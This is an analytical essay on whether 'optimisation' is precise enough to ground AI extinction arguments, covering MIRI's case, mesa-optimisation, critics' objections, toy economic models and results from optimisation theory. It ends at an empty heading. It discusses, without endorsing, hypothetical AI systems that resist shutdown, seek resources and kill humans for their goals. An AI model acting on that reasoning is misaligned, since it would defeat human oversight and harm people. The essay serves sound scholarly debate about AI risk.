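# The Concept of Optimisation and Whether It Is Precise Enough to Support Arguments for AI Doom

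## Where optimisation enters the argument that AI will destroy humanity

In mathematics and computer science, optimisation means finding the option that does best by a stated measure. An engineer might optimise a wing for low drag, for example. One argument that AI will destroy humanity also relies heavily on this concept. According to the argument, if someone builds an AI system far more capable than people, and its objective differs even slightly from theirs, the system will reshape the world to suit that objective, destroying everything people value and probably killing everyone.

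Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was already writing about AI in these terms in 2008. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, they write that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." MIRI's shorter statement, *The Problem* (2025), puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which disputes part of the argument, counts the British government's 2023 summit and California's bill SB 1047 among the political responses to such fears.

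### Choosing a route

The argument uses terms from decision theory, which a choice of routes to the railway station can illustrate. The ring road always takes 25 minutes, and the route through the town centre always takes 40. The motorway takes 20 minutes on four days out of five and 70 on the fifth, when there is a jam.

The *state space* is the set of possible outcomes, here arriving after 20, 25, 40 or 70 minutes. The driver's *objective* is the quantity the driver is trying to increase or decrease, in this case the number of minutes. A *preference ordering* ranks the outcomes from best to worst: 20, 25, 40, 70. Each road has a *probability distribution*, a list of how likely each outcome is. The motorway has an 80 per cent chance of taking 20 minutes and a 20 per cent chance of taking 70, while the ring road is certain to take 25.

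The ordering is not enough to choose a road. It ranks 20 minutes above 25 and 25 above 70, but the choice depends on how much worse a 70-minute drive would be. Choosing takes a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number that can be meaningfully averaged. A driver who minds every minute equally might score the four outcomes 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0. The motorway then averages 0.8 and the ring road 0.9, so this driver takes the ring road. Another driver has a train to catch in 22 minutes and scores the same outcomes 1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0. The motorway still averages 0.8 but the ring road drops to 0.1, so this driver takes the motorway. Both drivers rank the outcomes identically but take different roads. Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Optimization* that a ranking is enough to judge an outcome, but judging a plan with uncertain results takes a utility function.

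None of this determines which outcomes a system pursues. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the 2025 book, relies on a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or can be described by probabilities and a utility function. Evidence can correct the probabilities, but the utility function is a free parameter, so the same skill can serve different goals.

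If the car's navigation device minimises distance instead of time, its objective is a *proxy* for the driver's. It resembles the driver's objective, since short routes tend to be quick, but isn't identical to it. If the driver picked a road by rolling a die, the probability of a 20-minute arrival would be about 27 per cent (a one-in-three chance of the motorway, times 80 per cent). Probabilities like this, which hold when nobody is optimising, form the *baseline distribution*. Deliberately taking the motorway raises the probability to 80 per cent.

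### The argument in six steps

The 2025 book does not set its case out as premises and a conclusion. The nearest thing to a formal version is Bensinger's *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), which answered a request from the philosopher David Chalmers. Bensinger warns that people who expect ruin do so because of many lines of evidence and not because of a crisp deduction. His five premises concern "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as people do:

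- Unless such a system values human survival as an end, it will want to kill all humans if it can.
- It will not value human survival as an end.
- Early systems of this kind will become capable enough to act on that.
- If no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination comes first, these three defaults make ruin very likely.
- No such breakthrough is likely to come in time.

The word "optimise" appears in none of the five. It turns up one level down, in the reasons Bensinger gives for believing them, and in most of the writing he cites. With those reasons brought to the surface, the argument runs like this:

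1. Training an AI system is a strong optimisation process.
2. Training of this kind yields systems that themselves optimise.
3. The objectives of those systems differ from human objectives.
4. Strong optimisation of an objective that differs from the human one destroys nearly everything humans value.
5. Almost any objective also favours taking resources and resisting interference.
6. Humans will not be able to stop such a system.

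Therefore, if anyone builds such a system with methods like today's, humanity very probably loses everything.

Training is the most concrete of these. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), an automatic procedure adjusts every weight slightly after each output, depending on whether that weight made the right answer more or less probable, and repeats this billions of times. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) illustrates this method, called gradient descent, with a single number. To find the square root of two, the method starts from the guess x = 1 and minimises the objective (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2. The slope at x = 1 is 4x(x² − 2) = −4, so the objective falls as x grows. With a step size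 of 0.001, the next guess is 1.004. Repeating the step brings x closer to the square root of two, about 1.41421.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, write the general training problem as minimising E(f_θ) + λΩ(f_θ) over θ, where θ denotes the parameters and f_θ the model they define. E measures how badly the model does on the training data or task, Ω steers training towards simpler or more robust solutions, and λ sets the weight given to Ω. Training adjusts θ, and the objective belongs to the trainer. We call this *parameter fitting*.

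The claim that the trained model also optimises is worded in two ways. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined "mesa-optimization" for the case where a learned model "is itself an optimizer". Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that such a model has its own objective, which may differ from the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. On this wording, the model optimises by *internal search*, in which some computation inside it generates options, scores them against the model's objective and selects among them, as a chess program does with moves.

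MIRI words the step differently in *The Problem*, which says that a superintelligence will very likely show "goal-oriented behavior", meaning only that it persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. Bensinger assumes just as little about mechanism. In his sense, a system can have goals without having a model of itself or a separate component that holds the goal, and even without being a single system, as long as its outputs competently steer the world towards particular states. He contrasts this with the reflexes of the sphex wasp, which run their course regardless of the outcome.

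This wording draws on an idea that Yudkowsky set out in two blog posts. Almost none of the enormous number of ways to arrange the roughly 10²⁹ atoms of a Toyota Corolla would make a car, so a process that reliably produces cars is hitting a tiny target. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) generalises this by defining a powerful optimiser as a process that brings about outcomes that rank high in its preference ordering and would have been very improbable without it. He measures the improbability in bits. The definition requires a preference ordering and a baseline distribution, but no account of how the process works internally. The 2025 texts call this kind of optimisation *steering*. The book's supplement compares intelligence to an engine, which people recognise by the work it does, since a rocket motor and a hamster wheel have almost no parts in common. According to another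 page of the supplement, *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, once reinforcement learning has adjusted a model according to its success at tasks, the model's outputs have "a quality of steering".

The claim that the system's objective will differ from the human one rests on two possible gaps, which MIRI calls outer and inner alignment. The trainer's objective may fail to capture what people want, and the system may end up with an objective other than the trainer's. MIRI regards the inner problem as the more fundamental. Maier and colleagues add that training would miss even a perfectly specified objective, because models are finite, data are limited and algorithms stop short of the best solution. After comparing training with natural selection, *The Problem* states that "outer optimization for that loss function doesn't generally produce inner optimization in that direction". The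 outer optimisation is parameter fitting, so the inner one must be something else, but the sentence doesn't specify whether it is internal search or steering.

The next claim is that a small difference between objectives ends in disaster. Bensinger cites an older MIRI slogan, "Optimization Amplifies", meaning that hard optimisation magnifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent academic version. If human value is fragile, then optimising the world for a modified version of an accurate description of human values produces a result that is worthless by the original standard. The paper's small example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People assign 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two cases where only one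 train turns, and 0 to both turning, since the trains then crash. The agent controlling the switches assigns the same values to the first three states but 1 to the crash, so it crashes the trains when left to optimise. "Optimise" here means shifting probability towards states of the world that the agent values, so this is steering.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states more cautiously that the policy maximising the expected value of a proxy need not maximise the expected value of the target, even if the two are positively correlated in some reference setting. The paper adds that this does not make every proxy harmful. Its formula does not specify what makes the selection, so it covers both parameter fitting, where a training run selects the policy, and steering, where a finished system chooses its own plans.

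The claims that an AI would seek resources and resist interference rest on what Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, called instrumental convergence, the idea that a wide range of final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. *The Problem* applies this to an AI that "is optimizing a goal". Shutting the system down or giving it a new goal makes the old goal less likely to be achieved, so the AI has reason to prevent both. Bensinger notes that the argument needs a stronger claim than Bostrom's: that most goals favour strategies that kill all humans, given the opportunity. In both texts the running system does the optimising. Maier and colleagues reach the same conclusion from parameter fitting, in which developers optimise systems for performance and autonomy. In their account, these "optimization pressures" favour the emergence of behaviour that keeps a system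 functioning and improves its capabilities.

The last step of the argument concerns a contest between humanity and a superintelligence. MIRI asks readers to picture the superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, which comes to about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI argues that interference would not help much, because such systems would "stubbornly reorient towards particular targets" despite obstacles. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plan at once when an opponent blocks it and keeps playing to win.

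This kind of persistence is a different property from improbability, and Flint bases a definition of optimisation on it, here called *physical tendency*. He defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to evolve from a broad range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. One example is a building crew sealed in a chamber with materials, food and a blueprint. The contents of the chamber tend towards a finished house, and if a wall is knocked down overnight, the crew will rebuild it. Flint considers the behaviour of the whole chamber, without dividing it into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised.

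### One word, four things

| Sense | What changes | Towards what | Steps that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter fitting | The numbers that define a model | A better score on the trainer's objective | 1 and 3; also 5 in Maier and colleagues' version |
| Internal search | Which option a computation selects | A high score on the model's own objective | 2 and 3 |
| Steering | The probabilities of outcomes in the world | Outcomes high in the system's preference ordering | 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 |
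| Physical tendency | The configuration of a whole physical system | A small set of target configurations | 6, and the resistance in 5 |

A system can fit one of these senses of optimisation without fitting the others. Training fits the parameters of a network that picks out faces in photographs, yet Flint does not count the finished network as an optimising system. A navigation device searches through routes and scores them, but if the driver ignores it, nothing on the road changes. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts and returns there after a push, though it has no parameters to fit and does not search. A growing tree also tends towards a target, but Flint sees no way to say which part of it is doing the optimising.

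People in the field had noticed the ambiguity by 2019. Skalse's *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019) separated systems that solve a computational problem, such as a program running gradient descent, from systems that push their environment in a certain direction, as humans do. Skalse thought that some safety arguments conflate the two. In the comments, one reader replied that a solver would not usually turn itself into an agent, but that an outside training procedure could turn it into one. Another argued that the distinction does not hold, since any solver on a real computer already rearranges matter. Skalse answered that this view was possible but often misleading. In *Selection vs Control*, published the same year, Demski argued for a similar division of optimisers into two clusters, but said he had no precise formal statement of the difference.

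Recent popular versions of the argument use the word "optimisation" less. Soares, on the podcast Clearer Thinking, speaks of "weird alien drives", and AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* states its core premises in terms of goals. Like optimisation, these goals or drives have to connect what training does to a model with what the model later does to the world. Dovetail, the research group behind the railway example, lists a formal definition of optimisation among its core research problems. Its page *Defining optimization* says that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it", and that the concept matters because powerful AI is dangerous through its ability to optimise its environment strongly.

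If "optimise" changes its meaning between one step of the argument and the next, the second step does not follow from the first. Strong optimisation of a model's parameters during training does not by itself imply that the trained model steers the world strongly, and a theorem about steering applies to the model only if it steers. The argument therefore needs either one exact sense of optimisation throughout, or several exact senses with reasons for moving from each to the next.

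## The objection that the concept is too vague

Critics who call the argument vague may mean that it is untestable, invalid or empty. Suppose a garage advertises a service that makes cars "run better". The claim is untestable if the garage never explains what running better means, because no road test could prove it wrong. The reasoning is invalid if the garage measures lower fuel consumption and then promises faster acceleration, because the second doesn't follow from the first. The claim is empty if "better" may refer to whichever of a hundred readings happened to improve, because almost any service would then make almost any car run better.

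The claim that a superintelligence is a powerful optimiser could fail in the same three ways. "Optimiser" may have no definition, it may have several that the argument switches between, or it may have one whose free parameters, such as the objective and the baseline distribution, can be set to give any verdict. Critics of the case for AI risk have made all three complaints, but usually about related terms such as "intelligence" and "goal-directedness" rather than "optimisation" itself.

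### No definition to test

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah makes one of the few direct statements about the word "optimisation" in his Alignment Newsletter. Another researcher, Paul Christiano, had said that people usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible. Shah doubted that AI risk is such a problem, because nobody has a formal statement of it that avoids "intuitive concepts like 'optimization'". He took this as a reason to think the problem may need more time, not as a reason to dismiss it. In the same issue he gives a 70 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence would be something like a mesa-optimiser if it is built within 20 years using essentially current techniques. Nobody can check that forecast until people agree on what counts as a mesa-optimiser.

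*Dreams of AI alignment*, an essay on the danger of suggestive names, lists "optimization pressure" and "outer optimizer" as examples. Calling the training process an outer optimiser may suggest that it intends something. One commenter on the essay replies that the threat model could be wrong in many ways, but that those errors wouldn't come from word usage.

On the podcast EconTalk in 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen said he had asked well-informed people whether there was "any actual mathematical model of this process" by which AI would end the world. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes his conclusion that some 20 years of serious discussion had not produced one. With COVID and climate change, he said, people can look at a model, decide whether they like it and test it against data. Cowen also had a political reason for raising the standard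 of proof. According to the episode summary in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he thinks people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint from inside the industry in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They write that they want to engage with critics who say the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world, but find "no standard argument to respond to".

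A definition would make some steps of the argument testable, because they concern systems that already exist. For example, once someone specifies what counts as internal search, experiments could check whether training produces models that do it. The later steps would remain untestable, since nobody can build a superintelligence as an experiment to find out whether humanity survives. For those steps, a definition would give Cowen the assumptions he asked for, which people could criticise, but not the data to test them against.

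### Several definitions, and a slide between them

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) sets out the usual reasons for expecting AI systems to have goals. Goal-directed systems would be commercially useful, training may produce them even if nobody intends it, and a system with inconsistent preferences wastes resources, which gives it a reason to become more consistent. Grace points out that "goal-directedness" may mean something different in each of these reasons, and that possibly none of them concerns the kind that leads a system to seize control of everything.

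One kind of optimisation is utility maximisation, which means always taking the action with the highest expected utility. A utility maximiser usually has reason to control anything that affects its utility. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be happy with red cubes, but they will fight over energy if it is scarce. Grace allows exceptions, such as a maximiser that is easily satisfied or cares only about the near future.

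Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes towards a goal without maximising a utility function. A thermostat is a simple example. A system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire would be much further along the spectrum. Grace imagines a house-tidying robot between the two, which runs on a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". The robot would steer the house towards tidiness without any internal search. It would not look for strange new ways to keep the house tidy, and nothing in it would push it to become a more consistent maximiser.

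Commercial pressure might favour pseudo-agents. If utility maximisers tend to fail badly whenever their objective is slightly wrong, customers will notice smaller failures first and buy something else. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways.

The pressure towards consistency may not lead to utility maximisation either. Grace imagines a system that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears but pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, so it decides to value them equally. It now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so it is as inconsistent as before. Grace suspects that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones. More broadly, she argues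 that these pressures have finite strength, and that nobody has measured that strength or how much goal-directedness disaster requires.

In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger offers a reason for moving from one sense of optimisation to another. He argues that original scientific work requires a system to direct its thinking relentlessly towards the question at hand, and that developers would then struggle to keep it from being just as strategic about the outside world. If he is right, commercial demand for AI scientists would lead to the dangerous kind of goal-directedness. But he also writes that he knows of no good source that fully captures his side's case for expecting goal-oriented behaviour by default.

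Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a similar objection about "intelligence". They think the word's ambiguity makes the argument for existential risk from AI invalid, a stronger complaint than that its central terms are undefined. They reduce the argument to two premises. The singularity claim holds that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon accept both, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. The singularity claim needs general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. The orthogonality thesis needs instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal, which they connect with "optimisation power".

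Müller and Cannon then try using a single sense of "intelligence" throughout the argument. A general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do, so the orthogonality thesis looks false for it. A chess program has only instrumental intelligence and deals only with the board. To threaten humanity, it would have to start thinking about its electricity supply and the people who might turn it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could think about those things would not also ask whether chess is worth winning. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but cannot think that some things matter more than Go, a limit that seems arbitrary to them.

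In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player can consider whether killing everyone has negative utility, but it will conclude that it doesn't, because for it "utility" means winning at Go. He notes that intelligence can make some conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

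Häggström also thinks that reflection would rarely change a final goal. An AI that wants paperclips and considers preserving ecosystems instead can judge the change only by its present goal. It will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which usually means keeping that goal. The exceptions are bargains. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI changes its goal, and offer 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. Häggström leaves open how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals, and he admits that moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's goals, leaves part of the question unsettled.

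His reply answers the charge of invalidity by using "intelligence" in the same sense in both premises. The remaining dispute is whether a very capable system would keep its goal. It is harder to do the same for "optimisation", because the training procedure and the finished model are different optimisers. Even if one definition covered both, the doom argument would still need a reason, such as Bensinger's, to think that strong optimisation by the training procedure leads to strong optimisation by the model.

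### A definition that fits anything

A weakness of Häggström's defence appears in his reply to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't recognise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that in that case its goal had never been to maximise paperclips. It had been something like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up". But he could give the same kind of answer whatever the machine did. If a system's goal is whatever would explain its behaviour, then every system pursues its goal, however it behaves.

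Yudkowsky's definition of an optimiser has a similar weakness, because it doesn't specify the preference ordering. Someone could rank a boulder's resting place above every other spot on the hillside, and the boulder would then count as hitting a tiny target. The result also depends on the baseline distribution, and no measure proposed so far has every desirable property.

Defenders of the concept can answer this objection by specifying the objective and the baseline before looking at the behaviour. Anyone can name Stockfish's objective before a game begins, so the prediction that it will beat a human player could turn out false. This isn't possible with a superintelligence because, according to the doom argument, nobody knows what its objective will be. Defenders of the argument therefore have to show that the danger follows from nearly any objective, or from the kinds of objective that training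 is likely to produce.

### Models offered in reply to Cowen

*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* responds directly to Cowen. Its author at first thought a model would be pointless, partly because there seemed to be "enough degrees of freedom to make the model say anything".

The model begins with a textbook economy in which n consumers trade m goods but produce nothing. Consumer i starts with a quantity e_ij of each good j and has a utility function u_i, which rises whenever the consumer gets more of any good. At prices p_j, each consumer chooses final quantities x_ij to maximise u_i, subject to the budget Σ_j p_j x_ij ≤ Σ_j p_j e_ij. Consumer 1 is a superintelligent AI that also chooses whether to trade (k = 0) or kill everyone else and take their goods (k = 1). The theorem is that an equilibrium with k = 1 always exists, and that no other equilibrium gives the AI higher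 utility.

For example, suppose the AI owns 1 unit of timber and 3 of steel, the only human owns 3 of timber and 1 of steel, and each values a bundle at √timber + √steel. Without trade, the AI scores √1 + √3, or about 2.73. If they trade at equal prices, each ends up with 2 units of each good, and the AI's score rises to 2√2, or about 2.83. If the AI instead kills the human and takes their goods, it has 4 units of each and scores 4.

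Optimisation appears in this model as utility maximisation, but only as an assumption. The model provides no evidence about whether training would produce a utility maximiser. The author admits that adding the option to kill "feels almost like cheating", and that the model does not show whether an AI could really do it.

The model also assumes that the victims' goods outlast them. One commenter proposed adding what people produce, since the AI might do better by keeping them alive. In the example, if the human's timber and steel exist only while the human is alive to supply them, killing leaves the AI with just its own stock and a score of 2.73, so it does better to trade. If more than about 6 per cent of the human's goods survive, killing scores higher again. Changing this one input can reverse the result, which seems to confirm the worry about degrees of freedom. But the input is now explicit,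 so people who disagree can argue about its value.

One reader of another model suggested that it, too, might satisfy Cowen. A project called Modelling Transformative AI Risk built it in Analytica, a program for models with uncertain quantities, and based it on a report about power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The user enters six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier events having happened:

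- Systems with advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness become feasible.
- People have strong incentives to build them.
- Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive.
- Some misaligned systems seek power and do enormous damage.
- The damage grows until humanity has lost power permanently.
- This loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

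The core of the model multiplies the six probabilities. Entering 0.6 for each gives about 5 per cent, while 0.8 for each gives about 26 per cent. The estimates of experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report give a median result of about 9 per cent, though the experts differ widely. Users can also give weight to broader considerations, such as how reliable long-range forecasts tend to be.

The model's inputs refer to planning and strategic awareness rather than optimisation. These concepts are also somewhat vague, and participants in one workshop on the model agreed that "advanced capabilities" was too vague a term. The model helps people find the step on which they disagree, but they cannot use it to settle who is right because its inputs are personal judgements.

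### How much the argument can keep without precision

David Chalmers asked for less than Cowen did. He wanted a standard source for the argument, "preferably laid out as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion". Explicit premises are easy to supply, and *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on a paper by Cappelen and colleagues, repeats a version with only two: AI systems will improve until they become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. This argument is valid and doesn't use the word "optimise". But anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the second premise, and the usual reasons for believing that premise rely on the concept of optimisation.

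Bensinger cautions that the case is a "probabilistic update" and not a deduction. This fairly answers the charge of invalidity, since evidence can support a conclusion without proving it, but the terms still need to be clear. Suppose someone begins with a 10 per cent probability of ruin, or odds of 1 to 9, and then learns four facts, each three times as likely if ruin is coming as if it isn't. If the facts are independent, the odds rise to 81 to 9, a probability of 90 per cent. If they are really one fact worded four ways, the odds rise only to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent.

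Vague terms make it hard to know which case applies. Bensinger's evidence for goal-oriented AI includes the disadvantages of inconsistent preferences, the incentives to build agents, and human evolution. Grace asks whether such considerations support the same kind of goal-directedness, a question that matters as much for a probabilistic argument as for a deductive one.

Another reply is that useful concepts often come before their definitions. Engineers were sending information by telegraph long before Claude Shannon defined information mathematically in 1948. A comment in the discussion of *Why Agent Foundations*, a post on the search for exact concepts of this kind, makes the same point about force. In 1665 people knew that heavier objects need a harder push, but they lacked an exact concept of acceleration. Force's reliable relationship to mass and acceleration later justified confidence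 in its definition. The discussion lists optimisation among the concepts that still need such a definition.

The same discussion contains a reason not to wait too long. Engineers might try to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio by requiring zero correlation between the signal and the secret. Suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1, all equally likely, and the device transmits its square. The correlation is zero, but a listener still learns whether the secret is 0, which is about 0.92 bits of what Shannon called mutual information. Requiring zero mutual information would rule out this leak. One commenter objected that no finite set of measurements can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. Others replied that the definition still gives engineers the right target.

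Ordinary concepts are enough to argue that it is dangerous to build machines more capable than people when nobody knows how to choose their objectives. Even the commenter who found many specific accident scenarios poor thought there was a good case for at least thinking about the risk. Without a precise concept of optimisation, it is harder to support the claims that a slight difference between objectives is enough for disaster and that almost nothing of value would be left, because these are claims about amounts. Grace notes that nobody knows how close to human values an AI's objective would have to be. MIRI's estimate of a more than 90 per cent chance of extinction is acceptable as a personal judgement, but without definitions other people have little way to check the steps behind it.

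## What mathematical optimisation theory supplies

Mathematical optimisation theory defines its terms exactly, which is one reply to the charge of vagueness. *AGI is likely to be cautious* disputes a well-known claim about what optimisers do to things their objectives leave out, and a commenter on the post replied that this was "a straightforward claim from optimization theory". The theory does support the claim under certain conditions, but it starts from an objective and a list of options, and the doom argument has to establish both.

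### Problems, optima and guarantees

In *Evolution strategies for robust optimization*, Kruisselbrink (2012) defines an optimisation problem by a search space of candidate solutions, one or more objective functions that score them, and constraint functions that rule some out. The candidates that satisfy every constraint form the *feasible set*. For example, a factory designing a one-litre tin could search over all pairs of radius and height, try to minimise the area of metal, and allow only shapes that hold a litre.

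The *global optimum* is the best score that any feasible candidate reaches. Several candidates may reach it, and some problems have no global optimum. For example, there is no smallest number greater than zero. A candidate is merely a *local optimum* if no nearby candidate scores better but a more distant one does. The function 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² has a local minimum of −5 at x = −1 and a global minimum of −32 at x = 2, with a peak between them at x = 0. Gradient descent moves downhill in small steps, so it reaches the local minimum if it starts from x = −0.5 and the global minimum if it starts from x = 0.5.

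A *convergence guarantee* is a proof that an algorithm will get as close to the optimum as desired if it runs for long enough. Some also establish how fast this happens. When gradient descent minimises (x − 3)² with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from 3 by 0.8, so 50 steps shrink it about 70,000-fold. Other guarantees have little practical value. Trying every candidate is certain to solve any finite problem, but a hundred on–off switches have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings, and a computer that tested a billion settings a second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

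An algorithm that can't test every candidate needs some assumption about those it skips, because any of them could be far better than the best one found so far. Kruisselbrink concludes that global optimisation is practically unsolvable in general. Practitioners assume that similar candidates have similar scores, and they settle for the best solution they can find with limited resources. So no theorem guarantees that an AI system, however intelligent, will find the best plan for an arbitrary objective. But the doom argument requires only a plan good enough to defeat humanity.

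### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved what happens without any such assumption. They consider problems with a finite number of candidates and possible scores, and algorithms that learn about a problem only by testing one candidate after another. Let f be the function that gives each candidate its score, m the number of different candidates tested, and d the sequence of scores found. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

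Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over every possible function f. In other words, all algorithms do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Someone looking for the highest score does no better by climbing towards high scores than by heading for low ones or choosing at random.

A game with three boxes in a row shows how this works. Each box is either empty or holds one coin, and a player may open two. Ann and Ben both start with the left box. Ann expects neighbouring boxes to be alike, so she opens the middle box next if she has found a coin and the right-hand box if she hasn't. Ben makes the opposite choice. Over the eight possible ways to fill the boxes, Ann and Ben collect eight coins each. Ann collects seven coins to Ben's five in the six arrangements where the middle box matches at least one neighbour. Ben makes up the difference in the other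 two, where he collects three coins and Ann collects one.

The theorem is compatible with superintelligence. A system could beat people at science, business and war while doing no better than random search on average over all possible functions. Almost all of those functions are patternless noise, and Wolpert and Macready say that the problems practitioners meet are certainly not spread evenly over them. The theorem applies equally to human problem-solving, yet people clearly do better than chance on the problems they face.

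The theorem doesn't show that a strong general optimiser is possible either. The probability that algorithm a gets results d after m evaluations is Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) P(f), where P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f. Good results are likely only if the algorithm suits the problems that are likely to come up. Wolpert and Macready stress that the algorithm has to exploit the particular structure of those problems, and that it isn't enough for them to have some structure. How much structure engineering, persuasion and military strategy share, and whether one system could exploit all of it, are empirical questions.

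Someone who concludes from the no-free-lunch theorem that optimisers can't work is treating real problems as random draws from all possible problems. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges argues that people who expect doom because most possible minds would have harmful goals misuse averages in a similar way, by treating AI systems as random draws from all possible minds. Developers instead start from human data and from systems they already have.

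This is a fair objection to any argument that relies only on the number of possible goals. But Wolpert and Macready's point about structure is a problem for Gyges too. Even if training doesn't select objectives at random, it may not select an acceptable one. To be confident that it does, someone would need to know which objectives training favours. Gyges accepts that values concerned with humans can still be bad for humans, and gives the example of negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters most.

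### Variables left out of the objective

The claim that the commenter defended dates from 2014. In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) complained that talk of AI as a new form of life brought religious thinking into a technical field. In the discussion that followed, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, described a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

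Whether it happens depends on the constraints and the shape of the objective. For example, a machine might manage an island with 10 square kilometres of usable land and have an objective that depends only on x, the area of solar panels. The islanders also need farmland, with area y, which the panels do not need.

If panels and farms share the island, the machine maximises the panel area x subject to x + y ≤ 10, where y is the farm area and neither area is below zero. The optimum is x = 10, which leaves y = 0. The islanders lose all their farmland, even though the objective doesn't penalise farming. The machine can do serious harm without finding the exact optimum, since a plan with 9.9 square kilometres of panels leaves at most 0.1 for farms.

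Now suppose the farms are on a second island, so that the limits are x ≤ 10 and y ≤ 10. The best x is still 10, but y no longer affects what the machine can achieve, so it can be anything from 0 to 10. Gradient-based methods would leave y at its starting value. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for problems like this one, checks only the corners of the feasible set, so it would set y to either 0 or 10. That extreme value would result from how the algorithm searches, since the machine gains nothing from it.

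Finally, suppose the farms are back on the first island but the machine maximises x − x²/10. Each extra panel now adds less than the one before, and beyond a certain point more panels lower the score. *Multivariate Optimization*, a set of lecture notes from American University, gives the standard test that the slope must be zero in every direction at an optimum inside the feasible set. Here the slope with respect to x is 1 − x/5, so the best x is 5, with a score of 2.5, and y may be anything from 0 to 5. The islanders may therefore keep half the land, but the machine would score the same if they kept none.

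So the machine has a reason to eliminate the farmland only if farms and panels compete for a limited resource and the objective keeps rising until that resource runs out. The resource's *shadow price*, as economists call it, combines both conditions into one quantity. It is the rate at which the best attainable score rises as the supply grows. When the machine maximises x on the shared island, each extra square kilometre of land adds 1 to its score, so the shadow price is 1. When it maximises x − x²/10, more land adds nothing to its score, so the shadow price is zero.

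If the shadow price of land is above zero, however low, taking the last of the farmland still raises the machine's objective. For example, the objective x − x²/24 stops rising only at 12 square kilometres, which is more than the island has. The shadow price is then about 0.17 instead of 1, but the best plan still leaves no farmland. For a real AI, the contested resources might be energy, land and raw materials. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later proved a more general theorem about objectives that omit some of what people value.

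### When the machine is uncertain

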